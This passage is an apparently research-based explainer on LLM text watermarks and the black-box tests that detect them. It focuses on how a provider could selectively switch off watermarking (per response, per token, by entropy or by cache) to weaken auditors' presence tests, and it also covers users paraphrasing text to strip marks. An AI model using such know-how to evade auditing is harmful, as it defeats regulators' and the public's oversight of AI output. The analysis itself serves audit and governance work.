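# Selectively disabled LLM watermarks and the tests that try to detect them

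## What a text watermark is, and who would switch it off for some outputs

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator of a language model adds to text as the model generates it. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a detector with the operator's secret key can measure it and, over a long enough passage, judge whether the text came from that model. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini consumer products since 2024. On 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act began requiring generative AI providers to mark their systems' output, and within days Anthropic disclosed that it would watermark all text from every Claude model released after that date, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday recount in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026).

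An operator can also apply a watermark to only part of the output. It might leave the mark out of every second response, one word in twenty, or wherever the next word is nearly certain. Each gap leaves less evidence for anyone testing for the watermark. How much less depends on where the gaps are and which test they run.

### Sampling, and a keyed change to it

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 entries or more. At each position it computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities,

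p(k) = exp(l(k)/T) / Σ exp(l(i)/T),

and the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. Four words with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent at T = 1 have about 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent at T = 0.5.

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. In bits it is −Σ p log₂ p, which comes to 2 for four equally likely words, 1.85 for the 40-30-20-10 split, and only 0.03 when one word has 99.7 per cent and three others share the rest. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the opening of a routine programming loop as a low-entropy example. A programmer and a model would continue it with much the same characters, so the text provides very little evidence of which one wrote it.

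A text watermark acts when a language model samples its next token. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a rule that takes the model's probabilities and a key and returns new probabilities. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2024) sorts the prominent schemes into three families according to what the rule does.

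The Red-Green watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced, changes the probabilities themselves. The software takes the context, meaning the last few tokens (a single token in the simplest version), and combines it with the watermark key to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to every green logit before it applies the softmax. Suppose the text so far is "At the market she bought some", four fruits are the only plausible continuations, and the generator has put plums and figs on the green list. With δ = 2 and T = 1, the weight of each green word grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4:

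| Word | List | Logit | Probability | Logit with δ = 2 | Probability with δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apples | red | 1.39 | 40% | 1.39 | 14% |
| pears | red | 1.10 | 30% | 1.10 | 10% |
| plums | green | 0.69 | 20% | 2.69 | 51% |
| figs | green | 0.00 | 10% | 2.00 | 25% |

The two green words together rise from 30 to 76 per cent. The split changes with the context, so no single fruit gains much over a long text. The boost has very little effect where the model has no real choice. If apples had held 99.7 per cent and the other fruits 0.1 per cent each, the green pair would have gone from 0.2 to about 1.5 per cent. A lower temperature leaves the model less choice, but it also enlarges the boost, because the software divides δ by T along with the logits.

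A Fixed-Sampling watermark leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged and controls how each word is drawn from them. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) replaces fresh random numbers with a long secret sequence and starts each response at a random point in it. In one variant, each entry in the sequence holds a number u between 0 and 1 and an ordering of the vocabulary. The software adds up the probabilities in that order and picks the first word at which the running total reaches u. If the order is apples, pears, plums, figs, with running totals of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and u is 0.65, the software picks pears. Over all possible values of u, it still picks pears 30 per cent of the time. Kuditipudi and colleagues call the method distortion-free because a single response has the same distribution as one from the unmarked model.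 However, two responses to the same prompt are identical if they start at the same point in the sequence.

Some watermarking schemes derive their randomness from the context, so when a context recurs, they favour the same tokens again, which distorts the text. *BiMark* (2025) summarises a remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024, called a cache-augmented watermark. The software keeps a record, or cache, of the contexts it has already used and watermarks a token only if its context is new. Otherwise, it draws the token from the model's own probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Google published and Anthropic based its own scheme on, does something similar.

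### Is this text marked, and is this model watermarked?

A teacher who suspects that a language model wrote an essay needs keyed detection, in which someone who holds the watermark key tests whether a given text carries the mark. This requires neither the model nor the prompt. An auditor who has a chatbot account but no key, and no particular text to examine, needs a presence test, which uses only prompts and responses to check whether the model behind the service is watermarked at all. Gloaguen and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot set the temperature and sees only the output text, not the probabilities.

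Both are hypothesis tests. Each starts from the null hypothesis that there is no watermark, stated precisely enough to predict what the data should then look like. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The tester fixes a threshold in advance and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. If the test is sound, that threshold caps the false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts or unwatermarked models that the test wrongly flags. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when there is a watermark. Selective disabling lowers power but doesn't change the false positive rate, which depends only on texts and models without a watermark.

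For a Red-Green watermark, keyed detection is a matter of counting. The detector recomputes the green list at each of the n positions in the text and counts the green tokens, G. A writer who does not know the key should land on green about γn times, so

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

gives the surplus in standard deviations. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a passage of 36 tokens should contain 9 green ones by chance and contains 28, for a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the detector flags only texts with z above 4, the false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. At that threshold, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and responses of 200 tokens, the test caught 98.4 per cent of watermarked texts. Most of the misses were texts with low entropy.

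The null hypothesis in keyed detection, that a text is not watermarked, is unusually solid because testing it doesn't require a statistical description of unwatermarked text. That description would have to cover human writing and the output of every other model, and *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) notes that nobody can write it down. Because the green list is random, each token from a source that does not use the key is green with probability γ, whatever the style. Kuditipudi and colleagues also avoid describing unwatermarked text in their test for Fixed-Sampling. They compare how well the text fits the real key sequence with how well it fits freshly drawn ones, and the rank of the real fit gives the p-value.

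In a presence test, the tester doesn't have the key and so cannot know which words a watermark would favour. The tester can only look for a regularity that an ordinary model should lack, such as a preference for certain words that depends on the last few tokens, or responses that repeat too often. The p-value is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about how ordinary models behave. According to a theorem in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025), no detectable scheme can preserve the model's original distribution when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly and the key stays fixed, which makes such a test feasible.

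The two questions can have different answers. For example, keyed detection may find nothing in a few lines of code written by a watermarked model. Establishing that a chatbot is watermarked also doesn't tell an auditor anything about who wrote the teacher's essay.

### Who would switch it off

Research on watermark security usually assumes that the provider is honest and that the user may try to remove the watermark. In the setting of Kuditipudi and colleagues, the user requests a text, edits it to escape detection and publishes it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) tested such edits in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They had other models paraphrase watermarked text, pasted watermarked passages into longer human-written documents, and asked volunteers to rewrite texts to remove the watermark. Strong human paraphrasing weakened the watermark, but the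 detector still found it after 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. These users edit finished text and do not know the key. Their edits do not affect a presence test, because the tester collects responses directly from the model.

Selective disabling happens before there is a text to edit and requires control of the sampling software, so the provider is the party that can do it. The provider wants keyed detection to keep working while presence tests fail, which is an awkward combination. Gloaguen and colleagues try selective disabling in an appendix, as an "adversarial modification" of the watermarking scheme that might hide it from their tests, though in the body of their paper "adversary" means the outsider who queries the model.

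Liu and colleagues suggest that customers may be less willing to use a service they know is watermarked, and that disclosing a watermark exposes it to attack. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attacks. An outsider who has confirmed that a watermark exists can try to learn its pattern, then forge watermarked text to discredit the provider or remove the watermark more efficiently than by blind rewriting. A malicious user may also switch to a model without a known watermark.

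A provider that must mark its output but would rather not has a different aim. It would benefit from a watermark that an inspector can find but most customers never receive. Nemecek and colleagues note press reports of users who cancelled subscriptions after Anthropic's announcement, and recall that OpenAI had built a text watermark and explained in 2024 why it would not release it. A firm that marks its text early risks losing users to competitors who offer unmarked output, and *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that such pressures encourage "minimal, firm-specific, and performative watermarking". This incentive is not evidence that any provider has acted on it, but it explains why a regulator might ask for more than proof that a watermark exists. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes that providers document how much of the output subject to the marking duty they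 watermark.

A company that hosts somebody else's open model has the simplest way to switch off a watermark for some outputs. In schemes like the one in the 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which was designed to need no retraining of the model, the watermark is a step in the sampling code, and whoever runs that code can edit it. A host that sees no benefit in the watermark could remove it entirely, so disabling it for some outputs would make sense only if somebody checks for it, for instance under a licence or a customer's contract. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) distinguishes watermarks in the sampling code from those trained into the model's weights. Editing the sampling code would not be enough to turn off a watermark in the weights.

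### Where the gaps can lie

The marked share, ε, is the fraction of responses or tokens to which the watermark still applies. The crudest way to lower it is to leave whole responses unmarked. Gloaguen and colleagues disabled the watermark for one query in every two, three or five, which leaves ε at 1/2, 2/3 or 4/5. Keyed detection still works as before on marked responses, but the unmarked ones contain no watermark to detect. A presence test pools many responses, so the unmarked ones dilute the watermark's signal.

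The software can also decide token by token, skipping the watermark on each one with a fixed probability. In this case ε is the fraction of tokens left unmarked, and the watermark is weaker in every text. The ETH group tried this on Fixed-Sampling watermarks with 1, 2 and 5 per cent of tokens unmarked. Even such small fractions can matter for these watermarks, because a single unmarked token early in a response can change the rest of it. Two responses that started at the same point in the key sequence then no longer match.

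A third option is to stop marking low-entropy passages, where the wording has little room to vary, and an operator may have legitimate reasons to do so. *AI Watermarking* (2026) explains that marking every output can be technically impossible in such cases, so formal definitions require a watermark only when stated conditions hold. Gloaguen and colleagues used the same kind of rule to make a watermark harder to detect from outside. They modified an older scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson so that it marks a token only if the preceding tokens were improbable enough. Nemecek and colleagues list entropy thresholds among the settings that an independent audit of Claude's watermark would have to cover and that nobody outside Anthropic can currently inspect.

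By design, Cache-Augmented schemes and SynthID-Text leave a token unmarked when its context, the tokens just before it, has occurred before. How much text goes unmarked depends on how far back the record of contexts reaches. Gloaguen and colleagues consider caches that span one user's queries, or those of all users, until the operator clears them. The reference code for SynthID-Text starts every response with an empty record and does not scan the prompt. Desyatirikov modified it so that contexts in the prompt also counted as already seen. The model remained watermarked, but the Red-Green presence test no longer had a marked token to measure, because it has the model copy a context from the prompt and then choose a word.

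## Three presence tests when the watermark is always on

Gloaguen and colleagues wrote a separate presence test for each of the three watermark families. They tried the tests on open models they had watermarked themselves, so they knew whether each model had a watermark. They kept the watermark on throughout the main experiments, and those results are the baseline for their later experiments with selective disabling.

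### Red-Green: a grid of verbs and digits

A Red-Green watermark derives its green list only from the context, not from any earlier text. A typical prompt in the test asks the model to complete the sentence "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits, and to write out the whole sentence. The repeated digit is the context, and the auditor repeats it enough times to fill the longest context the watermark might use. The words before it are the prefix. Changing "I ate" to "I bought" doesn't affect the green list, but changing the digit from 3 to 7 produces a new one. If the model is watermarked, some digits should therefore make a given fruit more or less likely, regardless of the verb.

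Gloaguen and colleagues work with log odds. If the model picks a fruit x with probability p, its log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). For verb i and digit j, they assume that

L(i, j) = a + s(j) + e(i, j),

where a is the model's own preference for x, e is random noise and s is the shift that the watermark adds. Without a watermark, s is zero for every digit. With one, it takes three values, which depend on the boost δ and the temperature T:

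- +δ/T if x is green and the other three fruits are red
- −δ/T if x is red and at least one other fruit is green
- 0 in all other cases.

These values are approximate, because the derivation keeps only the strongest of the competing fruits. In the earlier example with apples, pears, plums and figs, apples start at 40 per cent, or log odds of −0.41. With δ = 2 and plums and figs on the green list, they fall to 14 per cent, or −1.84, a shift of −1.43 rather than −2 but in the same direction. If half the vocabulary is green, about 44 per cent of digits should push x down, 6 per cent should push it up, and the rest should have little effect. Only about one key in 400 would give all nine digits the same effect and so hide the watermark from the test.

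An auditor runs the test as follows:

1. Try different lists of four fruits until the model stops giving the same answer every time. Its most frequent answer becomes the target word x.
2. Send each of the 90 prompts (ten verbs times nine digits) until it has produced 100 valid answers. Convert the share of answers that name x into log odds, and enter them in a grid with one row per verb and one column per digit.
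3. Subtract each row's median from that row, which removes the effect of the verb. Estimate σ̂, the standard deviation of the remaining noise.
4. Flag every cell below −1.96σ̂ as red and every cell above +1.96σ̂ as green.
5. Count the flags in each column and combine the counts into a statistic S, which is large when flags pile up under some digits and not under others.
6. Shuffle the 90 log odds at random over the grid and recompute S. Do this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled grids whose S is at least as large as the real one.

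Noise alone puts about 5 per cent of cells, or four or five out of 90, beyond the limits in step 4, and they land in random columns. A watermark can put all ten cells of a column beyond the same limit. To allow for the finite number of shuffles, Gloaguen and colleagues use the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval as the p-value, which is about 0.0005 even if no shuffled grid matches the real one.

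### Two versions of the noise estimate and the statistic

The paper and its released code do not compute quite the same thing. Desyatirikov, who reimplemented the test to audit Claude, describes two differences:

| Quantity | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| σ̂ | Take the variance across digits for each verb, then the square root of the median variance | Take the standard deviation across verbs for each digit, then the median |
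| S | Give each column the larger of its red and green counts, then subtract the smallest column value from the largest | Take the largest red or green count in any column, then subtract the smallest red count or the smallest green count, whichever is larger |

The two versions of S agree whenever at least one column has no flags, but they can differ greatly when every column has some. Suppose that four digits have nine red flags each and the other five have six green flags each. The paper's S is 9 − 6 = 3. In the code's version, the smallest red count and the smallest green count are both zero, so S is 9. The code's S is always at least as large as the paper's. Both versions give a valid p-value because the auditor recomputes the same statistic on every shuffled grid. In this example, however, the paper's version discards most of the evidence.

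The choice of σ̂ matters more. Suppose that four of the nine digits lower the log odds by d and that there is almost no noise. The paper's σ̂ measures variation along a row, including the variation the watermark causes, so σ̂ is about 0.50d. The limit for a flag is then 0.97d, which the shift barely exceeds, however large d is. With the usual sample variance, which divides by eight instead of nine, the limit is 1.03d and no cell is flagged. The code's σ̂ measures variation down a column, where every cell has the same shift, so a stronger watermark does not raise the limit.

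Desyatirikov compared the two estimates on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with SynthID-Text switched on and ten answers per cell. The code's σ̂ gave S = 10, the highest possible value, and p = 0.0005. The paper's σ̂ gave S = 5 and p = 0.0047. On the same model without a watermark, the code's σ̂ gave S = 1 and p = 1.00. SynthID-Text favours certain tokens according to the context, as Red-Green schemes do, although it is not strictly one of them. Gloaguen and colleagues had already detected it with the same test on Google's open Gemma-7B.

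The code's estimate has its own weakness because it uses the log odds before step 3 has removed the effect of the verbs. A strong effect of the verb on the choice of fruit therefore increases σ̂. It also undermines the shuffling in step 6, which treats all 90 cells as interchangeable.

### What the Red-Green test takes for granted

The test needs a model that varies its choice. If the model answers "plums" 99 times out of 100, a watermark can barely shift its answers. The digits must also cover the watermark's whole context. If the context reaches back into the verb, the green list changes from row to row and the column pattern disappears. All the answers must come from the same key, or from a small set of keys whose average effect is stable, and the watermark must be active when the model picks the fruit.

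The test also assumes that the digit does not affect an unwatermarked model's choice of fruit. An unwatermarked model that associated 7 with plums would produce the same columns as a watermarked one. Shuffling cannot distinguish the two, because it only checks whether the flags line up with the digits. The test therefore detects a dependence on context, and the auditor needs other evidence, such as a comparison with the same model without its watermark, to attribute that dependence to a watermark.

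More queries do not always increase power. Desyatirikov varied the strength of SynthID-Text, which picks each token in a knockout tournament between candidates, with a secret key deciding each round. With two rounds, the test found the watermark in all 30 trials at ten answers per cell. With one round, it did so in 7 per cent of trials at 100 answers per cell and 13 per cent at 1,000. More answers make each cell's log odds more precise, but σ̂ also includes real differences between verbs, which more answers do not reduce. A shift smaller than about 1.96σ̂ therefore stays below the limit however many answers the auditor collects.

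For a strong watermark, 100 answers per cell can be far more than necessary. At the full nine rounds, Desyatirikov's test succeeded in 30 of 30 trials with three answers per cell and in 28 of 30 with one. Shrinking the grid to three verbs and three digits reduced success more, to about two thirds of trials even with the exact probabilities, because nine cells allow too few distinct arrangements. An auditor with a small budget is therefore better off keeping all 90 prompts and sending each one fewer times.

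### Fixed-Sampling: counting distinct responses

A grid of log odds would not reveal a Fixed-Sampling watermark, but identical responses can, because responses to the same prompt match when they start at the same point in the secret sequence. Gloaguen and colleagues send the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times, collect responses of 50 tokens and count how many are distinct. A model without a watermark should almost never produce the same 50 tokens twice.

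The expected count under a watermark follows from a short calculation. Let n_key be the length of the secret sequence, and suppose that each response starts at one of its n_key positions with equal probability. One response misses a particular position with probability 1 − 1/n_key, and n independent responses all miss it with probability (1 − 1/n_key)ⁿ. Adding up the chances that each position occurs at least once gives the expected number of distinct responses:

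R(n) = n_key(1 − (1 − 1/n_key)ⁿ).

For n = 1,000, this comes to about 251 distinct responses with a key of length 256 and about 791 with a key of length 2,048. An unwatermarked model should produce about 1,000. Gloaguen and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the key length from the observed counts. On five models, their estimates were 256 to 259 for the shorter key and 1,831 to 2,107 for the longer one, so the formula describes the watermark well.

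The p-value is the weaker part of the test. Gloaguen and colleagues compute it with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two samples by checking how often a value from one exceeds a value from the other. One sample is the running count of distinct responses after each of 1,000 queries. The other is the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which the running count would match if no response repeated.

The Mann-Whitney test assumes that the values in each sample are independent. Running counts are not, since the count after 600 queries is the count after 599 plus either 0 or 1. An early repeat lowers every later count, and the test counts each lower value as separate evidence, which makes the p-value extremely small. Putting the expected counts for a key of length 256 into the standard formula gives about 10⁻¹²⁵, and Gloaguen and colleagues report 4.5 × 10⁻¹²⁵ for Llama-2-70B. Because the counts are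 dependent, this is not the probability that an unwatermarked model would produce such a result. The gap between 251 distinct responses and 1,000 is the real evidence, and it is convincing without a p-value.

The p-value is not calibrated for unwatermarked models either. If a model never repeats itself, every test produces the same running count and therefore the same p-value, so the false positive rate is zero at any threshold. In most of the published results for models without a Fixed-Sampling watermark, the median p-value is exactly 0.938. The standard formula gives that value for two sequences of 1,000 consecutive numbers offset by one, so these models probably almost never repeated themselves.

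The test can wrongly flag an unwatermarked model that repeats itself. By the same formula, about 50 repeats spread evenly over the 1,000 queries are enough to push the p-value below 0.05. Gloaguen and colleagues found that repeats decline roughly exponentially as responses get longer. Slightly more than 200 tokens would be enough to eliminate them even at a temperature of 0.4, where models vary their wording much less, but the main experiments used only 50. An auditor who doubts that a model's responses vary enough can ask for longer ones, at a higher cost.

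The test's power depends on the number of queries relative to the key length. In simulations, Gloaguen and colleagues found that power jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 before the number of queries reaches the key length. A provider could therefore use a longer key to increase the number of queries this test needs, but that would also weaken keyed detection.

### Cache-Augmented: one question with a used context and a fresh one

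A Cache-Augmented scheme does not watermark contexts already in its cache, so an outsider can compare the model with and without its watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues ask the model to write a random string of characters and then pick one of two fruits. The string is the context for the choice, and other users are unlikely to have produced it.

In the first phase, the auditor sends this prompt repeatedly and discards the first answer. The context is now in the cache, so the next 75 answers reflect the model's own probabilities. In the second phase, the auditor sends the same prompt 75 times but makes sure the context is not in the cache before each query. If all users share one cache, the auditor waits for the operator to clear it. If each user has a separate cache, the auditor can switch accounts or fill the cache with other queries. The watermark then applies to every answer, and since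 the key and the context never change, it always shifts the probabilities in the same way.

How hard it pushes depends on the scheme. Gloaguen and colleagues tested three, all of which use the key and the context to reshape the choice:

- δ-reweight settles the choice completely, so the model gives the same answer every time.
- γ-reweight puts the vocabulary in a random order, removes the first half of the total probability and doubles the rest.
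- DiPmark removes only the first α of the probability and doubles the last α, so it is gentler when α is below 0.5 and identical to γ-reweight when α is 0.5.

Suppose the model picks plums 60 per cent of the time and figs 40 per cent. Under γ-reweight, the share of plums becomes 20 per cent if plums come first in the random order and 100 per cent if figs do. Under DiPmark with α = 0.3, it becomes 30 or 90 per cent. Over many contexts the two cases average out to 60 per cent, which is why such schemes do not distort ordinary text. The test holds the context fixed, so the two cases cannot average out.

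Fisher's exact test then compares the two sets of answers. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both phases had the same underlying share of plums. With 45 plums out of 75 in the first phase and 15 out of 75 in the second, the p-value is about one in a million. With 23 out of 75 in the second phase, as one might expect from DiPmark, it is about 0.0005.

The null hypothesis is much easier to defend than in the other two tests because the auditor only has to assume that the same prompt gives the same probabilities in both phases. There is no need to assume that digits don't influence the model's choice of fruit or that a model never repeats itself. The practical difficulty is clearing the cache. In their experiments on open models, Gloaguen and colleagues assumed that it was empty before each query in the second phase. An outsider has to guess how the cache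 works, and if the guess is wrong, both phases show the model's own probabilities and the auditor can't detect the watermark.

An uneven choice also weakens the test. If the model picks plums 80 per cent of the time, DiPmark with α = 0.3 can move the share only to 60 or 100 per cent. In simulations with a perfectly even choice, the test had a power of almost 1 with at most 100 queries per phase, but real models rarely choose so evenly.

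### Results on seven open models

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven instruction-tuned models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, three sizes of Llama 2, Llama-3-8B, Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen2-7B. They describe 100 repetitions of each experiment and used five different watermark keys for the Red-Green schemes. Those schemes came in eight settings, which combined two ways of deriving the green list, a boost δ of 2 or 4, and a green share γ of 0.25 or 0.5. The table gives the range across models when the test matched the watermark:

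| Watermark | Median p-value | Runs that rejected at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Red-Green, eight settings, without Yi and Qwen2 | 0.000 to 0.020 | 54% to 100% |
| Fixed-Sampling, key length 256 | 10⁻¹²⁵ to 10⁻⁶⁰ | 100% |
| Fixed-Sampling, key length 2,048 | 10⁻⁸ to 0.004 | 100% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | below 0.001 to 0.018 | 56% to 100% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.5 (γ-reweight) | below 0.001 to 0.005 | 62% to 100% |
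| δ-reweight | below 0.001 | 100% |

A test that an auditor runs only once is less dependable than the medians suggest. A median of 0.018 means that half the runs gave a higher p-value, and some of those were above 0.05. The weakest example is the Cache-Augmented test on Llama-2-13B, which found DiPmark in 56 per cent of runs with α = 0.3 and in 62 per cent with α = 0.5. At the stricter 1 per cent level, the rate was 12 per cent for both. On the same model, the Red-Green test found one of the eight settings in only 54 per cent of runs, and on Llama-2-70B it found another in 64 per cent.

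The published tables seem to contradict each other on Yi-1.5-9B. Its median Red-Green p-value is 0.000 in all eight settings, so at least half the runs in each setting must have rejected at the 5 per cent level, yet the reported rejection rate at that level is zero in three of them. The table for the 1 per cent level shows a rejection rate of 100 per cent in every setting, and no test can reject more often at 1 per cent than at 5. Yi's Red-Green row at 5 per cent is identical to the Qwen2-7B row at 1 per cent, so it is probably a copying error, and the test worked on Yi throughout.

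The figures for Qwen2 are consistent, and they show that the test missed two watermarks in every run. The median p-values were 0.117 for one setting with δ = 2 and 0.179 for one with δ = 4. A weak boost cannot fully explain these failures, because the test detected watermarks with other δ = 2 settings on the same model.

The figures for Llama-2-13B have a similar problem. For DiPmark with α = 0.5, the median p-value is 0.0053, so the test should have rejected the null hypothesis at the 1 per cent level in at least half the runs, but the published rejection rate is 12 per cent. The medians and the rates may come from different runs, or one of them may be wrong. Until someone reruns the experiment, the 12 per cent rate is the safer guide to the test's power.

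False positives were uncommon. On unwatermarked models, the Red-Green test rejected in at most 5 per cent of runs at the 5 per cent level, and the Cache-Augmented test in at most 10 per cent. The Fixed-Sampling test rejected in 10 per cent of runs on Qwen2 and never on the other six models. It also rejected in 30 per cent of runs on Yi when that model carried DiPmark, a watermark from another family. All the Fixed-Sampling rates for Qwen2 and Yi are multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests about ten runs instead of 100, so they are weak evidence of a problem. They are consistent, however, with the concern that this test has no reliable false positive rate once a model begins to repeat itself.

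### Costs and the first commercial models

All three tests are cheap. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the costs at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in November 2024:

| Test | Queries | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | 8,100 | $2.43 |
| Fixed-Sampling | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| Cache-Augmented | 150 | $0.10 |

The Red-Green estimate is based on a grid of nine verbs and nine digits, although the experiments used ten verbs. The full ten-verb grid takes 9,000 queries and would cost about $2.70. Measuring the watermark's context length takes at least another 5,000 queries. This can be necessary for SynthID-Text, where the run of digits has to match the context length exactly. For the Cache-Augmented test, time is a bigger constraint than money. If the operator clears the cache every 1,000 seconds and the auditor waits that long before each of the 75 queries in the second phase, that phase takes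 almost 21 hours.

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the tests on three commercial models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They assumed a shared cache that cleared every 1,000 seconds, and lengthened the responses to 75 tokens for Claude 3, which varied its wording too little at 50. None of the nine p-values came close to significance:

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
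| Red-Green | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed-Sampling | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache-Augmented | 0.510 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. No provider had said that these models were watermarked, so there may have been no watermark to find. The results also cannot rule out a watermark that was too weak to detect or that worked on a different principle. After Google began watermarking text from Gemini's website and app, Gloaguen and colleagues tried the Red-Green test on Gemini 1.5 Flash through the developer interface. They again found nothing, which agreed with Google's account of where it applied the watermark. They did not test the website, where they would have had to collect thousands of answers by hand. Up to that point, the three tests had detected only watermarks that the testers had added themselves.

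## Switching the watermark off for one query in every two, three or five

Gloaguen and colleagues examined whether a provider could hide a watermark by applying it less often. They reran all three tests on Llama-3-8B with every second, third or fifth response unmarked, so the marked share ε was 1/2, 2/3 or 4/5 of responses. The marked responses carried the watermark at full strength.

The experiment covered nine watermarks: four Red-Green settings, two Fixed-Sampling key lengths and three Cache-Augmented schemes. For each, the table shows the matching test's median p-value over 100 repetitions. The "always on" column comes from the main experiments on the same model.

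| Watermark | Always on | ε = 4/5 | ε = 2/3 | ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green, all four settings | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fixed-Sampling, key length 256 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| Fixed-Sampling, key length 2,048 | 0.004 | 0.000004 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.028 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.5 (γ-reweight) | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.058 |
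| δ-reweight | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

When part of the output is unmarked, 26 of the 27 medians are below 0.05. The exception is DiPmark with α = 0.5, at 0.058 when every second response was unmarked. The median was never below 0.41 when the test was for the wrong watermark family or the model had no watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the tests "still work" and that the results are similar to those of the main experiments. The way each test is calculated explains why a diluted watermark remains detectable, and shows that the diluted and always-on figures are not comparable.

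### Red-Green: a weighted average of two probabilities

The auditor sends all the queries for one cell of the grid in a row, so a provider that skips every second query dilutes every cell equally. If the model picks the target fruit with probability p without the watermark and q with it, its share of the answers in that cell approaches

εq + (1 − ε)p.

This differs from p whenever q does. The digit therefore still changes how often the model picks the fruit, only by less.

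The test uses log odds, and averaging does not shrink those evenly. Suppose that four fruits are equally likely, so that p is 25 per cent, and that δ = 2 and T = 1. The two extreme cases are:

| Green list | Probability when marked | Shift when always on | Average when half the answers are marked | Shift when half are marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target green, the other three red | 71% | +2.0 | 48% | +1.0 |
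| Target red, the other three green | 4% | −2.0 | 15% | −0.7 |

The downward shift shrinks more because the unmarked answers still name the target fruit, which limits how far its average share can fall. Even if the marked answers never named it, the fruit would still get 12.5 per cent of all answers, a shift of −0.85. Strengthening the watermark by raising δ from 2 to 4 barely helps the auditor here, as it only takes the downward shift from −0.66 to −0.82. Downward shifts are also far more common than upward ones.

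The test flags a cell only if the size of its shift exceeds 1.96σ̂, where σ̂ is the estimated noise. With 100 answers per cell and a probability near 25 per cent, sampling alone gives the log odds a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the limit is at least 0.45, which a shift of −0.66 exceeds. If the verbs also influence the choice of fruit and raise σ̂ to 0.4, the limit becomes 0.78. The test would then flag nearly every cell with a shift of −2.0 but miss most of those at −0.66. More queries would not solve this, just as they would not for a weak watermark that is always on.

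The medians of 0.000 suggest that the limit still allowed detectable shifts on Llama-3-8B, but it may not on other models. In the weakest watermark that Desyatirikov tested, SynthID-Text with a single tournament round, the software draws two candidate tokens and keeps the one the key favours. Suppose that the key favours two of four equally likely fruits and the target is one of the other two. The target then wins 12.5 per cent of the time, a shift of −0.85. A Red-Green watermark on half the answers cannot push the target below that share, however large δ is. On Qwen2.5-3B, the test rarely found the single-round watermark, even with 1,000 answers per cell. The comparison is rough, because Qwen's favourite fruit took 72 per cent of the answers and a single round can produce both larger and smaller shifts. Still, a half-marked Red-Green watermark could plausibly escape the test on such a model.

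The medians also can't show how much the dilution weakened the evidence. The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can get, so a strong watermark can lose most of its strength and still produce a p-value of 0.000.

### Fixed-Sampling: fewer repeats, but still too many

Under a Fixed-Sampling watermark, the marked responses still repeat, while the unmarked ones should all be different. Out of n responses, (1 − ε)n are unmarked, so the expected number of distinct responses is

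(1 − ε)n + n_key(1 − (1 − 1/n_key)^(εn)).

With 1,000 queries, half of them unmarked, and a key of length 256, the auditor would see roughly 500 + 220 = 720 distinct responses and still find 280 repeats. With a key of length 2,048, the auditor would see roughly 500 + 444 = 944 distinct responses and 56 repeats.

A repeat requires two marked responses, so with a long key the number of repeats falls roughly with the square of the marked share. Marking half the responses cuts the repeats for the longer key from 209 to 56, close to a quarter. With the shorter key, marked responses repeat so often that the drop is proportionally smaller, from 749 to 280.

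The p-values should rise accordingly. The next table puts the expected running counts for 1,000 queries into the standard formula for the Mann-Whitney test:

| Marked share | Key 256: distinct responses | Key 256: predicted p-value | Key 2,048: distinct responses | Key 2,048: predicted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 10⁻¹²⁵ | 791 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4/5 | 445 | 10⁻⁶⁶ | 862 | 0.0002 |
| 2/3 | 570 | 10⁻³⁸ | 902 | 0.01 |
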